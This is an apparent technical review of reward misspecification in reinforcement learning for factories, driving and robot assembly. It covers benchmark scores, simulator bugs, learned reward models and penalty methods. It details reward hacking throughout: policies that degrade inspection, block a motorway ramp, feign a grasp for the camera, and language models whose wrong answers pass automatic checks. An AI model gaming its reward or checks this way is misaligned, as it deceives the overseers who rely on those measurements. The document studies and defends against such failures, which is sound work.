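This covers every shortcut that saves between 6,000 and 10,000 at a catch rate of 60 per cent, but only those that save between 9,500 and 10,000 at 95 per cent. If the shortcut doesn't always spoil the batch but raises the probability of a bad one by Δq, both limits are multiplied by Δq. False alarms widen the range, because if inspection also rejects a fraction f of good batches, a good batch already has an expected penalty of fL and spoiling it adds only (p − f)L. At a catch rate of 60 per cent, 5 per cent false alarms lower the bottom limit from 6,000 to 5,500.

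Raising the penalty to 10,000 ÷ 0.6, or about 16,667, brings the expected penalty back to 10,000 for every kind of defect only if inspection catches them all equally often. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of surface defects and 30 per cent of internal voids, and the two have been equally common, so that the average is 60 per cent. Even with the higher penalty, the expected penalty for a void is only 5,000, so a shortcut that saves 8,000 but causes a void still increases the expected reward. Training favours the defects that inspection misses, so a catch rate measured under the old controller will probably be too high for the new one.

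The policy can also raise its reward by changing the inspection. If 5 per cent of batches are bad, and the policy turns the parts so that the camera detects 40 per cent of bad batches instead of 60, its average reward rises by 0.05 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 100 per batch with no change in quality.

### Simulators as measuring devices

A simulator computes the position of every object, so sensor drift doesn't affect it. But its programmers decide which events it represents and how the software detects them, and a reward built from its output depends on these decisions.

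NVIDIA's *AlpaGym*, the company's free software for closed-loop training, scores drives in a companion simulator called AlpaSim. The sample reward that NVIDIA offers as a starting point adds up four terms:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress | +1 |
| Any collision | −10 |
| Leaving the road | −5 |
| Distance from the recorded drive | −0.01 |

None of these terms covers red lights, speed limits or comfort. NVIDIA lists comfort and lane keeping among common additions and recommends adding terms for failures that engineers notice in the simulated drives.

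A collision metric can register contact between two simulated vehicles, but whether they would have collided on a road depends on how the other vehicle behaves. NVIDIA explains that if the policy changes lanes where the human driver did not, a replay may keep moving the neighbouring vehicle along its recorded path. The simulator can then record a crash that a real driver would have braked to avoid. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* reports that the company has released a learned traffic model whose vehicles react to the car. With such a model, the collision count depends on how realistic those reactions are. If simulated drivers always give way, a policy can learn to push in without being penalised.

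The distance term has a different weakness because it scores similarity to the recorded human's drive rather than the quality of the driving. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) points out that a replay of the human's drive gets the best possible score on any such measure by definition. The term's small weight in NVIDIA's sample limits the effect.

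Bugs in a simulator can make it miss events or report ones that did not happen. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a competition for driving policies, lists its known faults. On one of the two tracks, the organisers had not enabled the off-road calculation, and its algorithm also had a problem. Some scenes could produce violations even for a car that followed the recorded human path. In October, the organisers fixed a fault that had wrongly failed cars for leaving their permitted corridor, and re-evaluated the existing official results. These faults affected the scoring of finished policies, but in training they would have changed what the policies learned. With no off-road calculation, for example, a penalty of 5 points for leaving the road would never apply.

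Competition entrants also have to choose their own measurements. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry whose training reward multiplies route completion by lane alignment, then subtracts penalties for straying from the route, colliding and leaving the road. The planner also learned to score candidate trajectories, using labels based on simulated collisions, road boundaries and progress. Those labels did not include the state of the traffic lights, and the team warns that the car can drive through a red light as a result.

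### Driving models trained on a benchmark score

Some teams use a benchmark score directly as the reward. A common choice is the Predictive Driver Model Score, which Dauner et al. (2024) introduced with the NAVSIM benchmark. They took it from a planner that had won a driving competition in 2023. The score is

NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) ÷ 12

NC is the score for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying within the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision, and C for comfort. Driving in the right direction has a weight of zero.

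Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, built 42 pairs of trajectories. The two in each pair matched on the scored properties, but one travelled against the direction of traffic, by 8.8 metres on average. The mean difference in score was 0.00002.

They then compared published driving models before and after reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD used the benchmark score as their reward, while Qwen-Drive used a variant with slightly different weights and an extra term for staying close to the recorded drive. The table gives the changes after training. In the last two columns, the model replans every half-second in a simulator, and the columns differ in how the simulator carries out the plans.

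| Model | Benchmark score | Driving in the right direction | Score with a tracking controller | Score with exact playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | +0.042 | −0.013 | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, large | +0.035 | −0.006 | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.026 | −0.001 | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.108 | +0.017 | +0.186 | +0.156 |

Both ReCogDrive models drove in the wrong direction slightly more often after training. For Qwen-Drive, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. NoRD improved in both direction and score, perhaps because it started from a much lower level and had more to gain from ordinary good driving. When a score omits a behaviour, a model is not penalised for getting worse at it, but training may still improve it.

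The reversal in the last two columns is more serious. A simulated controller follows the model's plan, smoothing it on the way, and the benchmark scores the resulting motion rather than the plan. After training, the small ReCogDrive model's average peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the peak in the simulated motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². When Zhu and colleagues removed at least 70 per cent of the jitter in heading from another model's plans, the average score changed by less than 0.01. The reward therefore put almost no penalty on rough plans.

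With exact playback, the simulated car moves as the plan specifies. Qwen-Drive left the road 26 times in 288 of these playback scenes before training and 111 times after. With the tracking controller, the count fell from 66 before training to 27 after. A real car also has a tracking controller, but it differs from the benchmark's, so neither count predicts how the car would behave on the road. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83 per cent of the trained model's plans had the car slowing down. The car often did not slow down, because each new plan replaced the slowdown with a higher speed.

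Thresholds also discard information. In Zhu and colleagues' NAVSIM tests, trajectories failed the comfort check in only 0.14 per cent of evaluations, so the check hardly distinguished between them. Sheng et al. (2026) had a similar problem in *ExploreVLA* when they tried to reward only those unusual trajectories that were safe. About 99 per cent of sampled trajectories scored above 0.6 on the benchmark, so a threshold at that level let nearly all of them through. Raising it to 0.9 began to separate safe trajectories from unsafe ones.

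Bench2Drive, a benchmark of difficult driving situations, takes its comfort thresholds from ordinary human driving, so a car that brakes hard to avoid a crash fails them, while one that barely moves passes. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a correlation of −0.73 between comfort and overall driving score across twenty published methods, and the method with the best comfort score had one of the lowest driving scores.

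### Rewards learned from images

A factory robot often has no sensor for the outcome that matters, such as whether a connector has clicked into place. Engineers can train a *success classifier* on labelled camera images and use its output as the reward. *PAKT* (2026) uses separate classifiers for four assembly tasks, including fitting a memory module and a busbar. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. A higher threshold gives fewer false successes but misses more real ones.

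Classifier errors also matter more when a single detection keeps the reward on. *WoVR+* (2026) uses classifiers for robot tasks that include packing a phone. They use only the current images, and once a classifier detects success, the reward stays on. If such a classifier wrongly reported success on 1 per cent of frames, independently of one another, a robot that never succeeded would have an 87 per cent chance of getting the reward within 200 frames. Real errors tend to cluster in certain poses, so this figure is too high for an average run. But clustering also lets a policy learn to exploit the errors, since one that reliably reaches such a pose gets the reward every time. Requiring several positive frames in a row helps with isolated errors but not with a pose that the classifier consistently misreads.

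*Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward only at the end of the task and aligns it with the criteria for accepting the work. The robot therefore gets no reward for activity that only looks like progress, but a person or system still has to determine whether the assembly meets the criteria.

Another kind of learned reward comes from human comparisons. People watch two short clips and choose the better one, and a model learns to give the preferred clip a higher total reward. When Christiano and colleagues developed this method for deep reinforcement learning in 2017, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the human judges approved. The judges wanted to reward grasping but couldn't tell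 from the camera's position whether it had happened. This differs from the error with the brick-stacking arm from the same year, which turned its brick upside down under a reward that exactly measured the wrong quantity.

Vision-language models can do the judging instead, but they are often too generous. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models for robots, one of which was GPT-5 prompted to score the frames, with human rankings of real robot runs. The models ordered 72 to 77 per cent of pairs as people did for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 per cent for using tools, where guessing would give 50. In one test, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards. The researchers blame a shortage of recorded failures in the training data. Factories with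 good records of scrap and rework may be better able to supply such failures than most laboratories.

The clearest measurements of false success come from *CriticHack* (2026), in which Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer, using a learned visual reward model called Robometer. In simulation, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When they trained with the simulator's exact record of the drawer instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong openings rose by 1.6, an increase within the margin of error.

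The same policies behaved similarly on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each condition:

| Policy | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

An engineer who checked only the success rate would have approved the Robometer policy, and the usual accuracy check would not have helped much. In the simulated runs before training, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, but it outscored a run that opened the wrong drawer only 54 per cent of the time. Wrong-drawer runs made up about 17 per cent of the failures, and successes outscored the other failures about 91 per cent of the time, so the average was still high: 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

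Luo and colleagues argue that training makes an outcome more common when it scores higher than the runs it can replace. Most early failures hardly moved any drawer and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer scored far higher, so training turned some of the low-scoring failures into successes and others into wrong openings. The researchers used this rule to predict, before training, which of three layouts of a block-stacking task would cause a similar problem. Stacks with the wrong block rose from 20 to 69 per cent in the layout they picked and did not increase in the other two.

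The error is harder to correct when the model is also used to detect success. In the training recipe published with *Robometer* (2026), the episode ends when the model detects success. On the drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that this detector reported success for 89 per cent of wrong openings and only 73 per cent of real successes. They largely removed the problem by redrawing each recorded run with the other drawers back in their original positions and scoring the new images. On the real robot, a policy trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials. The repair needs a simulator that can redraw the scene, and it only covers errors about which object the robot moved. It would miss a connector that is in the right socket but not fully inserted, because the connector would look the same after redrawing.

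### Checking the measurement

An auditor can start by replaying events whose outcome is already known, such as a real collision, a rejected batch and a good run. The auditor sends the records through the whole chain, from raw sensor data to reward, and compares the result with a calculation by hand. Wrong units and missing calculations usually show up at once. Replaying the recorded human path would have revealed the false violations in NVIDIA's competition. To test an inspection system, the auditor can send through parts with known defects and count how many it catches. If it catches 60 out of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent, and the shortcut that saves 8,000 pays anywhere in that range. The auditor should count each kind of defect separately. Replay can't show how the chain will handle an event that has never happened, and a new policy may produce such an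 event.

Injecting sensor faults tests the measurement chain under conditions that the records may lack. The auditor takes one recorded run and recomputes its reward with the analyser's readings frozen, biased by a known amount, delayed or missing. The plant's recorded behaviour stays the same, so any change in the return comes from the measurement. Faults that raise the return deserve the most attention, especially if the policy can cause them, for instance by running the column in a way that blocks the analyser's sample line. Missing data should make the reward invalid rather than be treated as harmless. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source driving system, attaches an availability flag to each part of its driving score and gives no total unless every required part is available.

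Some faults appear only when a separate instrument measures the outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward, but this helps only if the metrics don't depend on the same sensor or estimator as the reward. Luo and colleagues counted wrong openings from the simulated joints and contacts, which the reward model never received. In *RoboLongR* (2026), one annotator judged the success of real robot runs from video without knowing which method had produced them. This blinding prevents favouritism, but the annotator could still be misled by the hand in front of the object if the video came from the same camera as the reward's input.

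In a factory, the simplest independent measurement is a thorough test of randomly chosen batches that have already passed inspection. This test can show that a new controller has lowered the rejection rate only by making defects harder to catch. Suppose inspection rejected 6 per cent of batches under the old controller and rejects 3 per cent under the new one. If the thorough test finds defects in 4.3 per cent of passed batches under the old controller and 7.2 per cent under the new one, the real defect rate is 10 per cent under both.

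## Why more training can make the result worse

A small error in a reward often does no harm early in training. While a policy is still bad at its task, almost any change that raises the proxy reward also improves its performance on the task. For example, a car that learns to stay on the road does better under any sensible reward. Once these easy gains run out, more and more of the changes that still raise the proxy reward rely on a difference between it and the intended objective.

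Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 when a success classifier accepts its assembly and 0 otherwise, and the classifier never rejects a good assembly. At first the classifier accepts 80 per cent of assemblies, and 5 per cent of those are faulty, so 76 per cent of all assemblies are good (0.80 × 0.95). After the robot trains further, the classifier accepts 90 per cent, but 20 per cent of those are faulty. The average reward has risen from 0.80 to 0.90, but the share of good assemblies has fallen to 72 per cent (0.90 × 0.80).

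Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens to language models that earn a reward if an automatic check accepts their answer. If p is the share of answers accepted and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). It falls while the reward rises whenever

p × (rate at which q grows) > (1 − q) × (rate at which p grows)

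Wrong answers that pass the check also contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share, so their share can grow faster as it gets larger. Moya and colleagues assume an idealised, smooth training process and a check that never rejects a correct answer. Most factory classifiers reject some correct answers, but the same trade-off between p and q applies.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

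Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of rewards that can come apart in this way. Take two reward functions with expected returns J₁ and J₂. The pair is *hackable* if the set of policies under consideration contains two policies, π and π′, with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A change from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 point for each clean room, but the proxy counts only the attic.

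| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true return, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no change in which rooms are cleaned raises the proxy while lowering the true return. A proxy can also ignore differences in the rooms' value without being hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy of 1 point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 points together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

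These cases are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can act at random, the proxy that omits only the kitchen can rise while the true return falls. For example, suppose the robot switches from always cleaning just the kitchen to cleaning just the attic on a random half of days and doing nothing on the rest. Its proxy return rises from 0 to an average of 0.5, while its true return falls from 1 to an average of 0.5.

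Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. Over all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered, or only policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state. It fails for a finite list of policies, where any reward is unhackable with some other reward that ranks the listed policies differently and still distinguishes between some of them.

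The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, but the strictness of the definition matters more for an audit. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. Nearly every usable reward for a car or a distillation column is therefore hackable, so calling a reward hackable doesn't distinguish a good proxy from a dangerous one. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that experiments are needed to show when hacking occurs and how bad it gets.

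### Nine flawed rewards and more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the most direct experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained policies on flawed rewards in four simulated tasks, then made the policies more capable. In the traffic task, the policy sets the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers, on a motorway with an on-ramp or on a road that narrows from four lanes to one. In the epidemic task, it decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep the social-distancing rules, based on test results. In the blood-sugar task, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies.

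The table lists the nine proxies and what happened to the true reward as the neural networks grew.

| Task | True reward | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | Acceleration penalty too small | No |
| Traffic | As above | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | As above | Speed replaces journey time | Yes, suddenly |
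| Traffic | As above | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Health, economy and political cost | Health weight too small | No |
| Epidemic | As above | Political cost omitted | Yes, suddenly |
| Blood sugar | Low cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost | Yes, gradually |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Movement penalty too small | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Penalty for shooting added | No |

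The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and it fell suddenly for four of those. In the epidemic task, the larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see much sign of infection. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it caused political damage that the proxy left out.

A flawed proxy did not always cause harm. In Riverraid, where the proxy penalized shooting, larger networks shot less but survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

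Whether the blood-sugar result counts as a failure depends on what the true reward should be. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the view of a patient who cares most about cost, but a patient who cared most about health would see an improvement.

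Network size was one of four measures of capability. Pan and colleagues varied it for all nine proxies, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the task. They then checked each of the other three measures in a single task:

| Measure | Task | Result of more capability |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | Riverraid | True reward rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of the actions | Traffic | Proxy about the same, true reward lower |
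| Quality of the observations | Epidemic | Proxy about the same, true reward slightly lower |

They varied the precision by rounding the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps, and the observations by changing how much of the population was tested. The Riverraid result came from a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little, apparently the same one that did no harm when only the network grew. If so, longer training exposed a flaw that larger networks had not. An auditor who tests a reward with several network sizes should therefore also vary the training time.

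### The motorway merge, step by step

The clearest example of a sudden drop is the motorway merge, where an automated car on the ramp has to join a stream of simulated human drivers. The designer wants short journeys but rewards the average speed of all the cars, which seems like nearly the same goal.

With a small network, the car joins the motorway and the cars behind it slow down a little. With a larger network, it stops on the ramp and stays there. The average speed rises because the motorway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer have to make room. But the people on the ramp don't arrive, so the average journey time rises too.

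An invented example shows how average speed and average journey time can both rise. Suppose 20 cars each have a kilometre to travel, and two of them are on the ramp. If the two merge, every car drives at 20 metres per second and finishes in 50 seconds. If they stop, the other 18 drive at 25 metres per second and finish in 40 seconds, and the average speed across all 20 cars is 18 × 25 ÷ 20 = 22.5 metres per second. But after ten minutes, the two on the ramp have each spent 600 seconds on their journeys, so the average journey time is (18 × 40 + 2 × 600) ÷ 20 = 96 seconds, and it keeps growing for as long as they stay there.

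The flaw arises because average speed and journey time treat a stopped car differently. One stopped car out of 20 can lower the average speed by at most about 5 per cent, however long it stands still, but its journey time can grow without limit. With two cars on the ramp, blocking it raises the proxy reward once the other 18 speed up by more than about 11 per cent.

The reward favoured this behaviour in the small networks as well, but the larger ones were better at finding it. The change was probably sudden because partial versions of the behaviour don't raise the reward. A car that hesitates and then joins slowly disturbs the traffic more than one that joins promptly. An engineer who tested a series of small networks would have seen the true reward hold up and had no warning of the drop. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating such trends is not enough, and they tested detectors that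 compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one.

All of these networks were small by today's standards. The trusted network for this version of the merge had one hidden layer of four units. Engineers therefore cannot use the size at which the behaviour changed as a threshold for a modern driving model.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reproduced reward hacking in the same traffic, epidemic and blood-sugar tasks, though the blood-sugar task now used cost as the flawed proxy for the patient's health. Its main experiments compare training methods rather than network sizes, so they support the finding that these rewards are dangerous but don't test whether the drop is sudden. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the same benchmark to test a method that corrects a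 reward using human comparisons.

### Why a proxy that works today can fail tomorrow

Average speed is a reasonable choice of reward in ordinary traffic, where faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues checked this with a policy that imitates a standard model of human driving, and found that the two rewards were clearly correlated from step to step.

Pan and colleagues compared the proxy and true rewards across whole runs of their trained policies. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some in which the policy went on to hack its reward, and it was lower after training than near the start. It was negative only in the merging task with speed as the proxy. The correlation between two rewards therefore depends on the policy that produced the data as well as on the reward formulas.

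The *occupancy measure* makes this exact. For a policy π, it gives each combination of a state s and an action a the share of discounted time that the policy spends there:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …]

Here Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The shares add up to 1. The expected return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the average reward weighted by these shares. Training changes only the weights, not the reward formula. A reward error in a state that the current controller rarely visits has almost no weight now, but it can dominate the average once a new policy spends most of its time there.

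Suppose the traffic at a merge is always in one of three conditions, and the condition alone determines both rewards.

| | Proxy reward | True reward | Time under reference policy | Time under policy A | Time under policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowing traffic | 1 | 1 | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| Jam | 0 | 0 | 39% | 19% | 0% |
| Blocked ramp | 1.2 | −5 | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| **Average proxy reward** | | | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.20 |
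| **Average true reward** | | | 0.55 | 0.75 | −5.00 |

Under the reference policy, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.56. Policy A turns jams into flowing traffic and raises the average of both rewards. Policy B keeps the ramp blocked all the time, and has the highest proxy reward of the three policies but by far the lowest true reward. The reference policy's records contain very little evidence against Policy B, because only 1 per cent of them show a blocked ramp.

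### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this idea. They call a reward a *correlated proxy* if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true return than the reference policy. This is much less strict than the definition of hackability. A fall in the true reward during training doesn't count as long as the final policy still beats the reference, so an engineer has to compare versions of the policy separately to find out whether the last week of training did harm.

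The definition leads to a guarantee. Let ΔP and ΔT be the changes in the average proxy and true reward when a new policy replaces the reference, and let σ_P and σ_T be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Then

ΔT ÷ σ_T ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [ΔP ÷ σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

χ², the *chi-squared divergence*, measures how far the new policy's occupancy is from the reference policy's. To calculate it, one squares the new policy's share for each state and action, divides by the reference policy's share, adds up the results and subtracts 1. It grows rapidly when the new policy spends a lot of time where the reference policy spent little.

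For policy A in the example, χ² is 0.17, and the bound guarantees that the average true reward rises by at least 0.09. The actual rise is 0.20. For policy B, χ² is 99, and the bound allows the average true reward to fall by as much as 9.3. The actual fall is 5.55. Calculating the bound requires the proxy, the time shares, the correlation and the two standard deviations, but not the true reward of each condition.

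If we multiply the bound by constants and drop the terms that training can't change, the quantity to maximise becomes the proxy return minus a penalty, λ√χ², where λ = σ_P√(1 − r²). The penalty shrinks as the correlation improves. In the example, the reference policy scores 0.61, A scores 0.65 and B scores −2.8, so training would select A.

A real car has too many states to tabulate, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates how much more often each state and action occurs under the new policy, and the training program lowers the reward accordingly.

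A more common method, used in training language models, penalises differences between the actions two policies would choose in the same state. In a control task, small differences in action can add up. A policy that gives slightly less insulin every five minutes looks almost the same as the reference policy at each step, yet the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a column controller that opens a valve slightly too far every minute could empty a tank. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action differences cannot, in general, give a guarantee like the one above.

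In the motorway merge, the true reward was minus the average journey time. These are the median results of five training runs, in thousands:

| Training method | True return |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Proxy, penalty on action differences | −1.29 |
| Proxy, penalty on occupancy differences | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the policy did about 25 times worse than the human-like driving it started from. Either penalty prevented this, and the choice between them mattered much less than having one. Results also depended on the version of the occupancy penalty. A version based only on states, without actions, reached just −2.18. Another used a milder measure of distance and had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of its five runs must have gone badly wrong, and an engineer who trained only once could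 have ended up with such a run.

### Goodhart's law as geometry

Besides holding the policy near a reference, one can limit optimisation by stopping it early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues use the occupancy measure to explain when stopping early helps. They treat each policy's list of occupancy shares as a point in space. The points for all possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Ignoring directions in which policies cannot differ, two rewards rank all policies identically if the angle between their directions is zero.

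As a two-dimensional example, suppose a policy is a point in a room with a slanting wall. The proxy return rises by 1 point for each metre the policy moves north, and the true return rises by 1 point for each metre it moves north-east. Training on the proxy moves the policy north. After 10 metres, the proxy return has risen by 10 points and the true return by 7.1, so the proxy appears to be working.

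Then the path reaches a wall that runs from east-south-east to west-north-west. The only way to raise the proxy return further is to follow the wall west-north-west. Each metre along it adds 0.38 points to the proxy return and takes the same amount off the true return. After 20 metres, the proxy return is 17.7 points higher than at the start, and the true return is slightly lower.

The wall stands for a limit on what any policy can do, such as the number of cars that fit on a road. The reward had the same error before and after the wall, but until the wall, the direction that raised the proxy fastest also raised the true return. Each new wall changes the direction again, and the proxy rises less per metre. Karwowski and colleagues use this to explain why the true return becomes more likely to drop as optimisation continues.

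If the engineer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain in the proxy's own direction. In the room, θ is 45 degrees and the northward path gains 1 point a metre, so the threshold is 0.71 points a metre. The path along the wall gains only 0.38, so training stops at the wall. If the engineer knew that the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would be 0.34 and following the wall would be safe.

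Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial problems, including grids of up to 14 by 14 cells and random environments with up to 512 states. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. The rewards were random, so this figure doesn't predict how often an engineer's reward would fail. They calculated the policies directly instead of training neural networks, and increased the optimisation by gradually reducing the policy's randomness, which is only loosely comparable to adding training steps on a real project.

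Applying the rule to a vehicle would be difficult. The engineer would have to estimate the occupancy from many runs, which is expensive and noisy, and would need a reliable upper limit for the angle. Expert ratings of some runs could supply an estimate, but if the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

### What holding back costs

One objection is that a policy that has to stay close to the old controller can't get much better than it. If the best way to run a column uses a combination of temperature and pressure that the operators have never tried, that policy's chi-squared divergence is infinite, and the penalty rules it out. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the bound can fail to guarantee any improvement even when the better policy visits only familiar states.

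In the experiments, the share of the possible gain that is lost varies a great deal between tasks. The possible gain is how much better a policy trained on the true reward performs than the reference policy. The last column gives the share of this gain achieved with the best occupancy penalty.

| Task | Reference policy | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward | Share of possible gain |
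|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 21% |

In the traffic and blood sugar tasks, the penalty prevented reward hacking and kept most of the possible gain. In the epidemic task, it lost about four-fifths of the possible gain, but the result still beat the reference policy and was far better than the −29.57 from unrestricted training. Penalising action differences produced almost no improvement in the epidemic task and none in the blood sugar task.

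These figures are probably better than an engineer would get in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. An engineer relying on a proxy does not have the true reward to make that choice. The engineer could train policies at several strengths and compare them on a held-out metric, but each comparison fits the choice slightly to that metric.

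Early stopping has a similar drawback. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the permitted angle would begin to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

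Moya and colleagues show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable without more information. Suppose a classifier accepts two kinds of assembly, one sound and one faulty. The training record contains the same rewards whichever kind is faulty, so a method that uses only this record can't be guaranteed to make the faulty kind rarer without also making the sound kind rarer. This includes methods that penalize moving away from an old policy. Moya and colleagues correct the training by finding out the true result for a sample of accepted cases. In their language-model experiment, this reversed a fall in correctness.

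The guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it also depends on outside information. Estimating r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, requires measuring real outcomes on at least a sample of the reference policy's runs. A factory could thoroughly test some batches from the present controller before training a new one. The sample has to be large enough to include the rare conditions, since a few hundred ordinary batches could give a high correlation and still contain no example of the state that training will steer the new policy toward.

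## Checking the reward function before training

Keeping a policy close to a reference, or stopping its training early, limits the harm from a flawed reward but doesn't fix the reward formula. An auditor can often find the flaw before training, using only the formula, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode, and a few recorded or invented trajectories. Knox and colleagues devised eight such checks, which they call sanity checks, and applied them to published driving rewards.

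### Eight questions to put to the documents

| Check | Question for the auditor | Where to look | A bad answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does every term measure an outcome that someone wants? If a term only guides learning, what shows that it leaves the best policy unchanged? | Formula, design notes | A fault |
| Preference order | When everyone agrees that one run is better than another, does it get the higher return? | Formula, constructed runs | A fault |
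| Indifference point | At what accident rate does the formula score acting and not acting equally, and would the owner accept that rate? | Formula, safety targets | A fault |
| Loopholes | Does a bad habit of an earlier policy raise its return, compared with the same run without the habit? | Logs of earlier policies | A fault |
| Missing outcomes | Does the formula cover everything that the owner and the people affected care about? | Requirements, incident and maintenance records | A fault |
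| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Formula | A warning |
| Trial and error | How many versions came before this one, and what prompted each change? | Version history | A warning |
| Incomplete description | Could a stranger calculate the return of a recorded run from the documents alone? | Specification | A warning |

An earlier preprint by Knox and colleagues listed four faults and four warnings, with missing outcomes among the warnings. The journal version treats missing outcomes as a fault, which seems right because a reward function that omits an outcome gives the same score however that outcome turns out.

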